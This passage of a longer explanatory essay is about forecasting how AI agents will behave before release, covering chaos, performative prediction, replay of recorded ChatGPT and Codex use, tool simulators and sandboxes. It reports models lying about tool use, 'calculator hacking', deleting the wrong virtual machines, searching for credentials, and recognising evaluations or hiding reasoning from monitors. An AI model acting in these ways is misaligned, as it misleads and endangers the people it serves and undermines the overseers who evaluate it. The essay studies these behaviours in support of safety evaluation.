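With $q$ at 0.4, the best yes-or-no forecast of whether one supplier agrees to $42 will often be wrong. Over 10,000 independent orders, though, the share of agreements will fall within about 1 percentage point of 40% in 95% of cases. The overseer still needs a good estimate of $q$, because averaging over many orders reduces random variation but doesn't correct an error in the estimate. If the overseer uses 0.4 and $q$ is really 0.2, the share will be close to 20%.

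The forecast is much less reliable if the orders' results are correlated. With a correlation of only 0.05 between any two orders, the share of agreements among 10,000 orders varies as much as it would among 20 independent ones. The share could then easily be 10 points away from 40%, and adding more orders would hardly help. A change in the steel price would produce such a correlation. So would a mistake by the agent, since one policy handles every order and may repeat the mistake each time. Because this second source is in the policy, the overseer can look for it by running the agent on many different emails.

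### Why a pinball is hard to predict

Some environments are unpredictable even though their rules are simple and fully understood. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a ball that bounces without friction between three disks. The player wants to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

Let $b$ be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a disk, and $R$ the disk's radius. The ball strikes the disk at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$. A small error $db$ in the ball's position therefore changes the angle by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so its direction changes by twice that amount. By the time it has travelled a distance $L$ to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

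$$2L\,d\theta \;=\; \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db$$

With disks of radius 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely than the width of an atom.

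Better measurement extends the forecast very little. If the player can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error reaches 2.4 cm after three or four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, which is the atomic limit, adds fewer than nine bounces before the error grows that large. In the last section, the overseer's simulator was wrong about how suppliers respond, but here the forecast would fail even with a perfect simulator, because she can't copy the ball's starting position exactly.

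Heninger's analysis allows for skill at pinball. Professional players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, so they score mostly in the parts of the table where they can predict the ball's path. AI Impacts, the research group that published his analysis, adds that it is often possible to predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting its exact course. For example, a player could launch a thousand balls and learn how many typically last ten bounces.

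The LessWrong reply *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much. The same reasoning would show that humans can't carry out plans, since they also live among chaotic systems. The objection is right about agents that can keep correcting their course. A comment under another LessWrong post, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, adds that control of a chaotic system lasts only while the controller stays in contact with it. The purchasing agent can chase up a delay or order elsewhere if it checks on the delivery every day, but not if the company switches it off after it has sent the order.

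Knowing the rules of a system may not be enough to forecast what it will do. In pinball, for example, forecasting errors grow fivefold with each bounce. Nobody has worked out a comparable figure for negotiations with suppliers, so an overseer can't use the pinball example to estimate how quickly her forecasts of a negotiation will fail.

### When people adapt to the policy

Suppliers, unlike a pinball, may behave differently when the company changes its strategy. If the new agent always gives in after a third refusal, they will eventually learn to refuse three times. The environment terms then depend on which policy the company uses, and records of how suppliers treated the old agent become a poor guide to how they will treat the new one.

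*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical framework for predictions that affect what they predict. In its example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The central idea is the distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that would result from using a model with parameters $\theta$.

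The map's sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how much the world changes when the model does:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, $W_1$ is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work depends on how much earth moves and how far.

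Suppose the company's model has a single parameter, the price it expects suppliers to accept, and the agent offers that price. Suppliers get used to these offers, so the price they accept rises 50 cents above $40 for every dollar the offer is above $40. The company retrains the model every quarter on the latest prices. Starting from $46, the model's estimates fall to $43, $41.50 and $40.75, and approach $40. At $40, the model correctly predicts the prices that its own use produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. If the accepted price instead rises by $1.20 for every dollar, the estimates go from $46 to $47.20, $48.64 and $50.37, and keep rising.

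The general condition for retraining to settle is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under this condition there is exactly one stable point and retraining approaches it quickly. At or above the limit, retraining can fail to converge. Here $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss, the number that training tries to minimise, curves as the parameters change, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. For squared error in the valve example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is that suppliers react by less than a dollar for each dollar.

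An overseer who has the model and its loss function may be able to work out $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but $\varepsilon$ depends on the suppliers. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to language models, because their loss functions don't have the required curvature. And it assumes that using the same model always produces the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a supplier who takes a year to work out how the agent bargains.

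Some environments have no stable point. Suppose a company forecasts the chance that a delivery will arrive, and its staff chase the supplier whenever the forecast is below one half. If the deliveries they chase always arrive and the others never do, low and high forecasts are both wrong. If the company retrains on the results, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that sudden jumps like this are common in practice, because they arise whenever people act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold.

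### Correct forecasts of people who react to them

In the 1920s the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and make it wrong. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecast can allow for this reaction, as did Herbert Simon, who was writing about election polls.

Suppose valve makers produce more when they expect a high price, which brings the price down. The actual price is $60 minus half the price they expect. If an economist announces $50 and everyone believes her, the price will be $35. If she announces $30, it will be $45. But if she announces $40, it will be $40, so her forecast is correct even though everyone reacted to it.

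*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) gives conditions under which such a forecast exists. Let $R(P)$ be the price that results when the forecaster announces $P$. If $R$ is continuous and bounded, some announcement $P^*$ satisfies $R(P^*)=P^*$. At the lowest possible announcement, the resulting price can't be below the forecast, and at the highest it can't be above it, so if $R$ has no jumps, the two must be equal somewhere in between. The delivery example has no such point because its curve jumps from one side of the forecast to the other.

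To find $P^*$, the forecaster has to know $R$, including how far people will believe her. In the valve example, suppose makers average her forecast with their own expectation of $50. The correct announcement is now $38. If she announces $40, the price will be $37.50. Palacio-Vera considers these information requirements stringent and says that a forecaster may never learn the correct forecast even if it exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist at all unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

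It also matters whether people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who copy what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Savers in a bank run are trackers, and a widely believed forecast of a run can cause one. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, so a forecast of a jam tends to prevent it.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make forecasts that are correct on average, both overall and within many chosen groups, without knowing how people react to them. This holds even if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. The proof requires that the forecasts are partly random, that the outcomes lie within a fixed range, and that the forecasts can change the outcomes but not who the people are. The error shrinks in proportion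 to one over the square root of the number of cases.

Those cases have to come from issuing forecasts and watching how people respond. The method therefore works for an agent already in use, but an overseer with only the weights can't apply it before release.

Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass these tests and be useless. If a supplier always delivers at exactly the rate forecast, a published forecast of 50% is correct but doesn't help predict which orders will arrive. A forecast of 100% would also be correct, and every order would arrive. The forecaster is choosing the delivery rate as well as predicting it, so she can't use accuracy alone to decide which forecast to publish.

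### Eight runs of the same music market

Social scientists can rarely rerun history from the same starting conditions. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came close in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In two experiments with a total of 14,341 participants, they randomly assigned visitors to nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight, which the researchers called worlds, also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

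The experiments ran from October 2004 to March 2005, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. For every song, Salganik and colleagues calculated the difference in its share of downloads between each pair of worlds and averaged these differences. Some variation was bound to occur by chance, since each song in the first experiment received only about 17 downloads per world. For comparison, they split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured the difference between the halves.

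The songs' success varied more between the eight worlds than between halves of the independent group. It varied even more in the second experiment, where the website listed songs in order of popularity and the download counts were harder to ignore. A song's popularity in the independent group, which the researchers used as a measure of quality, only partly predicted its success in the eight worlds. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

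The songs are a little like the weights an overseer has access to. A forecaster can play the songs as often as she likes, and can even know how much people enjoy them when they choose alone, but she still can't tell which will become a hit in a given world. Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not remove this uncertainty. She would presumably do better if she watched the first few hundred downloads in one world, but then she would be observing that world rather than predicting it from the songs.

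The researchers expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, swapped the popular and unpopular songs in the displayed rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### Predicting individual lives

People's lives also happen only once. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik helped to organise, tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes. Teams received data on 4,242 families from a study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. The data covered the child's life from birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each family. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the household had been evicted. The organisers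 tested the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

The results, published in 2020, were poor. The best predictions from the 160 teams explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than guessing the average for every family. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries, many of which used complex machine learning.

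Unlike the music experiment, the challenge can't show how much of the prediction error came from chance and how much from ignorance. More families or better questions might have improved the predictions, and nobody could restart a child's life to see how differently it might have gone. The challenge does give a realistic idea of how well detailed records predict one household's outcomes. The same records can be much more useful for predicting averages, such as the eviction rate across a thousand similar families.

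### Sorting the purchasing agent's outcomes

The company could ask for forecasts of several things, and they differ in what the overseer needs besides the weights.

| Outcome | Main influence on the forecast | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Some supplier sells valves at $42 this month | The agent can keep trying | Evidence of its goal and skill, and of how alike the suppliers are |
| The share of 10,000 orders that arrive late | Luck averages out | A recent rate of late deliveries, and how far delays coincide |
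| Which supplier gets the next order | Small differences decide it | A detailed model of each supplier |
| The average price after a year | Suppliers adapt to the agent | Their reactions to this agent |
| Whether other buyers switch to the same valve | Buyers copy one another | Early sales figures from that market |

An outcome can move between rows when the company changes the question or the agent's powers. If the agent may approach only one supplier, the first outcome becomes nearly as uncertain as that supplier's answer. If the company's payment system rejects any order above $46 a valve, the overseer can predict without a model of the suppliers that the agent won't pay more through that system. But she needs to check that the agent can't pay by another route.

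## Replaying recorded use through a new model

A simpler method than importance sampling is for the overseer to give the new agent each supplier email in the company's files, along with the exchange that led up to it, and read the reply. She doesn't have to invent any emails or know the old agent's probabilities, and she can learn about actions the old agent never took. But she gets only one new reply per record and can't continue the exchange, because the next email on file responds to what the old agent wrote.

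In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replay old ChatGPT conversations through a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave, then compare the forecasts with what the model did after release. Most of the conversations they used are private.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps. First, the researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model and delete everything after each chosen message. Second, the candidate model writes the next reply. Third, an automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking. Fourth, the researchers fix written instructions that another language model uses to grade replies for each kind of misbehavior, and they count how often it occurs, which gives the forecast. Fifth, after release,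 they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

Using the same graders for the forecast and the later measurement makes the comparison fair, but the forecast is then of the rate the graders will report, which may differ from the true rate. If a grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and the measurement can agree perfectly while both are half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They started with GPT-5 and forecast the three later releases. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concerned honesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The researchers excluded business customers, conversations with attached files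 and anyone who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

### How the forecasts compared with real rates

The researchers compared replay with a test that OpenAI already used before releases, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine of the content categories. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate in one of these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change.

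Four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the only release the researchers forecast without having seen the results, and the other nine are retrospective. Replay was right on all four GPT-5.4 cases, and the difficult prompts were right on two. Replay's only miss in the 13 cases was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. When smaller changes are included, replay was right on 20 of 27 cases and the prompts on 16.

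Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting its direction. Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But any method that separates common kinds of misbehavior from rare ones will score well on this measure, because some kinds are a hundred times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for simply assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

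The researchers had preregistered a test comparing replay with the assumption that rates would stay the same. The test scored each forecast by how probable it made the counts that followed. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so there is no evidence that it has an advantage (p = 0.66).

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
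|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly. But replay also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they actually rose. That error lowered replay's score by about as much as the accurate forecast had raised it.

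Replay's largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Replay forecast rates better than assuming they would stay the same in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore most useful where rates change, which is where an overseer most needs help. However, she can't know before release which categories will change, so she can't rely on replay only for those categories.

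OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but not to detect a 20% increase.

### Which forecasts came before the answers

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. They first looked at the real rates on April 21. The table shows the April forecasts, which they made without knowing the real rates but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

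After seeing the answers, they found two mistakes in the comparison figures and corrected them. One was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption that rates would stay the same look less accurate than it was.

These changes affected the p-values. In the comparison with difficult prompts, the p-value was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The researchers don't count the last figure as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. In the comparison with unchanged rates, the three values were 0.64, 0.20 and 0.66. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, therefore didn't clearly beat either alternative.

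### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong in two ways. The openings may be out of date, because people ask the new model for different things or because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. The test set-up may also differ from the real service, for example in the software that runs the model or in what a web search returns. The researchers use the term "environment fidelity" for how closely the set-up matches the service.

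To separate the effect of the set-up from the effect of the openings, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 had been in use and then replayed its own conversations through it. The model and openings now matched those in real use, so apart from chance, any difference from the real rates had to come from the set-up. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to openings from its own conversations with its replies to openings from GPT-5.2's. The set-up was the same both times, so that difference showed the effect of the openings.

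Most of the largest errors came from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues mainly blame the software they used to run the model, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and report that they have since fixed this. This mismatch is the same kind of problem as the serving faults in the first section. Errors from the set-up can also point in the opposite direction to the remaining errors and partly cancel them, so fixing one kind may make a particular forecast worse.

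The small effect of the openings is encouraging, but the study covers only successive versions of one product over about seven months. If a new version could suddenly do something people had wanted for years, they would start asking for it, and no old conversation would contain those requests. The researchers don't claim that their results would hold after such a jump. Use also changes from week to week without a jump. In the typical category, the rate varied more between weeks with the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this.

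OpenAI now uses replay before releases. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a public report on safety testing, it replayed GPT-5.5 conversations through both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. Comparing the two simulations removes errors that affect both equally. The clearest predicted increase was in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When the company checked GPT-5.5's replayed rates against its real ones, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior.

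The card contains no assessment of the forecasts OpenAI had published for GPT-5.5, because the company had since changed its simulation too much to make a fair comparison. Outsiders need the fifth step to judge how good these forecasts are, and that step works only if the developer keeps the old procedure running long enough to finish it.

### When the model uses tools

To write a chat reply, a model usually needs only the conversation so far. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over the network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The files it would need may have changed or disappeared since the recording, and often nobody can rebuild them exactly. The overseer could connect the candidate model to live systems instead, but then the test itself might cause the harm she is trying to forecast, such as deleting data or leaking a password.

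Williams and colleagues use a second language model to write the responses that the tools would have given. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original run, so that a repeated request gets the same answer and a similar one gets something plausible
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands
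- a database of past tool requests and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

The original run also helps the simulator reproduce failures, such as a brief service outage. The researchers consider this important because models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

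This is strong evidence that the aids help, but weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate. The judge, GPT-5.4, also wrote the simulated responses, and another judge might notice things that it missed. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated runs passed as real 42% of the time. To use the bound on long runs in the second section, an overseer would also need an upper limit on the simulator's error per step, and a judge's failure to see a difference doesn't provide one.

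The old run helps the simulator less the more the new agent differs from the old one. If the new agent opens the same files in a slightly different order, the old run contains nearly everything the simulator needs. If it tries a completely different approach, the simulator has to make up more of the responses. Importance sampling also becomes less reliable as the agents differ more.

Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. In an encouraging check against real use, OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its own employees' use of the model. One employee had asked Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran its clean-up on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work.

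OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with the next model, Astra. The company's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's on the same tasks. Astra was more likely than Sol to search for credentials, but most other kinds of flag became less common. Simulated runs passed as real 42.6% of the time.

### Whether the model can tell

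Replay should also make it harder for a model to recognise a test, since real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure how much it helps. They gave each finished conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or from a test. They also searched the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Finally, they looked for metagaming, or reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

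| Measure, for GPT-5.2 | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judges it to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | about 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

On all three measures, replay is close to real use and far from the alignment tests. The separate copy seemed to rely largely on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

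The second and third measures count only what the model writes down. A model can also reason about oversight without deciding whether it is in a test, so researchers track metagaming separately. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives the example of a model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it otherwise. Such a model might behave well in a replay but badly in real use when it believes nobody is watching. The article reports metagaming in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of real ChatGPT use, after people checked each case.

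Models show slightly less awareness of being tested in replay than in real use, though one might fear the opposite. A possible explanation, given in a reply on the GreaterWrong page for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is that models tend to remark on being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and this may happen less in a replay without simulated tools.

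The result for Astra is less reassuring. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed Codex runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original recordings. OpenAI notes that several models produced those recordings, so their rate isn't directly comparable, and that metagaming was about equally common in replay and real use. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this removes only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought.

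METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had raised this concern in June when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far less bad behavior, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It thought tests before release couldn't settle the question, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Astra's count could have halved because the model had improved or because it had become better at hiding bad behavior.

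### Replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers collected it by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three GPT-5-series models and compared the results with rates from real ChatGPT use.

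Forecasts based on WildChat conversations, which were two or three years old, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. Even so, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

Replaying recorded use works much less well for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with using tools and carrying out tasks than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so an evaluator can learn little from them about how an agent handles a month of purchasing.

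Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behavior from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge without seeing the model's reasoning.

A public collection of conversations such as WildChat lets people compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that Anthropic's automated auditing tool, Petri, had also scored, the two methods agreed on which model ranked higher in 53 of 55 pairs. The agreement is puzzling because Petri tests for rare and serious misbehavior in invented scenarios, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether everyday conversations reveal something about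 serious risks or Petri's overall score depends largely on everyday faults.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the overseer replays $n$ openings and finds no case of some failure. If its true rate is $p$ and the openings are independent, the chance of a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

This falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is below about $3/n$. For 100,000 clean replies the limit is 0.003%, which matches Sheahan and Carroll's figure for their WildChat sample.

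In the Astra replay, the monitor's highest severity level is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and no run reached it. Over 54,218 tasks, that puts an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of such actions. If the monitor would catch only half of them, the bound doubles to about 1 in 9,000. If the model behaves well because it has recognised a replay, the bound doesn't apply to real use.

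The runs also have to represent the use the overseer cares about. A thousand clean replies to one supplier's email put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate for that email, but they give no limit for emails from other suppliers.

Replaying enough conversations to detect very rare failures is impractical. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million would probably miss it, and an overseer would need 30 million conversations without a failure to conclude that the rate is lower than that. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, the failure would occur about ten times daily. The researchers suggest replaying suspicious openings more often and correcting for this afterwards, which is again importance sampling, but this doesn't help if the dangerous openings aren't in the records.

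An unfamiliar kind of failure usually has to occur more than once before someone notices it. When the researchers audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehavior, they assumed that the audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they ruled out, with 95% confidence, new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The assumption has little evidence behind it. The audit would have found calculator hacking in a replay of GPT-5.1 before its release, but the researchers ran it after the release, and calculator hacking is only one behavior and a fairly common one.

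### What users did next

All these checks compare one set of replies with another. In the notation of the first section, replay takes the history $h_t$ from the records and samples the new model's action from the policy term $\pi$, but never uses the environment term $E$.

One of the 20 categories is emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the model. Replay predicted 10.6 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 32.1. But OpenAI couldn't have learned how many people became dependent even from a perfect forecast. Replay can show how often the purchasing agent proposes $42 and how politely, but not how suppliers respond.

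Replay with simulated tools goes somewhat further, because the simulator answers each action and the agent's early choices therefore affect what it sees later in the task. However, the person who set the task takes part only up to the last recorded message.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of conversation, and their estimates didn't improve much. So small an improvement is plausible for a rate per reply, because most replies to ordinary messages are ordinary whatever came before. It would be less plausible for the price a company pays after ten emails, since that price depends on the later emails. The simulation would need a stand-in for the supplier, perhaps another language model, and the forecast would depend on how well the stand-in imitated her.

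Engineers who build self-driving cars met this problem earlier because they have large archives of recorded traffic. An open-loop test gives the new driving program each recorded moment and compares the action it chooses with what the human driver did. The next moment comes from the recording, whatever the program chose. In the test, a program that steers 10 centimetres too far left at every step is never more than 10 centimetres off, but on a road the errors would add up to 2 metres after 20 steps.

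Letting the program's car move freely through the recording solves that problem, but the recorded cars can't react to it. Suppose the recorded car behind is 30 metres back, and the new program drives 2 metres per second slower than the human did. After 15 seconds the recorded car hits the program's car, and the test counts a crash that a real driver would almost certainly have avoided by braking.

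In 2018, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues compared the two kinds of score in a driving simulator and found that two programs with the same error on recorded data could differ greatly in how well they drove. In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues found that the best open-loop scores on nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives, came from a planner that used the centre line of its lane and ignored all other traffic. Copying what a human did over the next few seconds mostly means continuing along the lane, so a program can do that well and still be unsafe on a road.

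More recent work tries to keep the convenience of recordings while recovering some of what they leave out. In 2025, Wei Cao, Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues generated artificial camera views from positions near the recorded route, so that a test could include the situations a program would reach after a small mistake. Scores from this test explained about 80% of the variation between programs in closed-loop results, compared with about 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. The closed-loop results also came from a simulator, so the comparison doesn't show how well either score predicts driving on a real road.

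## Software sandboxes and device simulators checked against the real thing

A sandbox is an isolated, resettable copy of part of the environment, where the agent can act without affecting the real one. The agent's own actions determine what it sees next, unlike in most replay. A sandbox also differs from OpenAI's tool simulator because it consists mostly of ordinary software that actually runs the agent's commands.

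### How a sandbox works

To build a sandbox for the purchasing agent, the company's engineers start with a container, a sealed compartment on a computer that has its own files and programs and only the network connections they allow. They install the company's ordering software in it and load a snapshot of the stock database and the agent's mailbox from Monday morning. They replace outside services with stand-ins, such as a fake mail server that accepts messages without delivering them and a small program that imitates a supplier's website. When the agent has finished, a checker searches the database for the right order. The engineers then delete the container and start a fresh one from the same snapshot.

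This restores, for everything inside the container, the four operations that one can perform on a program but not on the world. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to phone apps. It imitates 28 apps in a web browser and keeps everything an agent can change, such as messages, orders and settings, as structured text. Saving the text saves the whole simulated phone, and loading it into a hundred browsers makes a hundred identical phones. One server ran 256 of them at once and finished 256 tasks in about six minutes.

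The checker can also find changes nobody asked for, such as a message to the wrong person, by comparing the saved state before and after a run. The nine models that Wu and colleagues tested made unexpected changes in 4.7% to 14.5% of tasks. An overseer could hardly run this check on a real phone, because much of an app's data is on the app owner's servers.

### Copies and imitations

The ordering software in the container is a true copy, since it's the same program working on the same data. The supplier's website is an imitation, because the company has seen its pages but doesn't have its code, so an engineer had to guess how it behaves. Most of what can go wrong with a sandbox comes from the imitations and from things nobody put in.

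The largest omission from these simulations is other people's servers. Wu and colleagues' simulated phones have no fraud checks, sudden delays or server policy changes unless someone programs them in. Running the real app on an emulated phone often doesn't work either. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), popular commercial apps commonly detect emulators and may then demand a captcha (a puzzle meant to stop bots), a payment check or a new login. Xiaomi's engineers therefore run such apps on a pool of real phones and use sandboxes only for apps that behave normally in them.

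Some gaps between simulated and real devices are in the hardware. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), researchers testing a phone agent had to move tasks off their cloud emulators when the tasks needed text messages, a camera or real Bluetooth.

Snapshots also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) rechecked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites. They found that 47% either no longer worked or had an outdated recorded solution.

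The container also has no people in it, so no sales manager reads the email, and no security team wonders why the purchasing account is downloading the customer list.

Sandbox builders can add the features they know are missing. *WebForge* (2026) generates practice websites with the pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays that cleaner replicas lack. These make the test harder in roughly the ways real websites are, but an engineer still has to decide how often a pop-up appears.

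### Four places where a sandbox can differ from reality

Engineers have trained robots in simulators for decades and call the resulting problem the sim-to-real gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the idea to agents based on language models. They define the gap for a policy $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi_s$ is the policy's score in the simulator and $\psi_r$ its score on the same measure in reality. They trace the gap to four parts of the environment.

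| Part | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Observation: what the agent reads | Test users write in English, and some real users write in Chinese |
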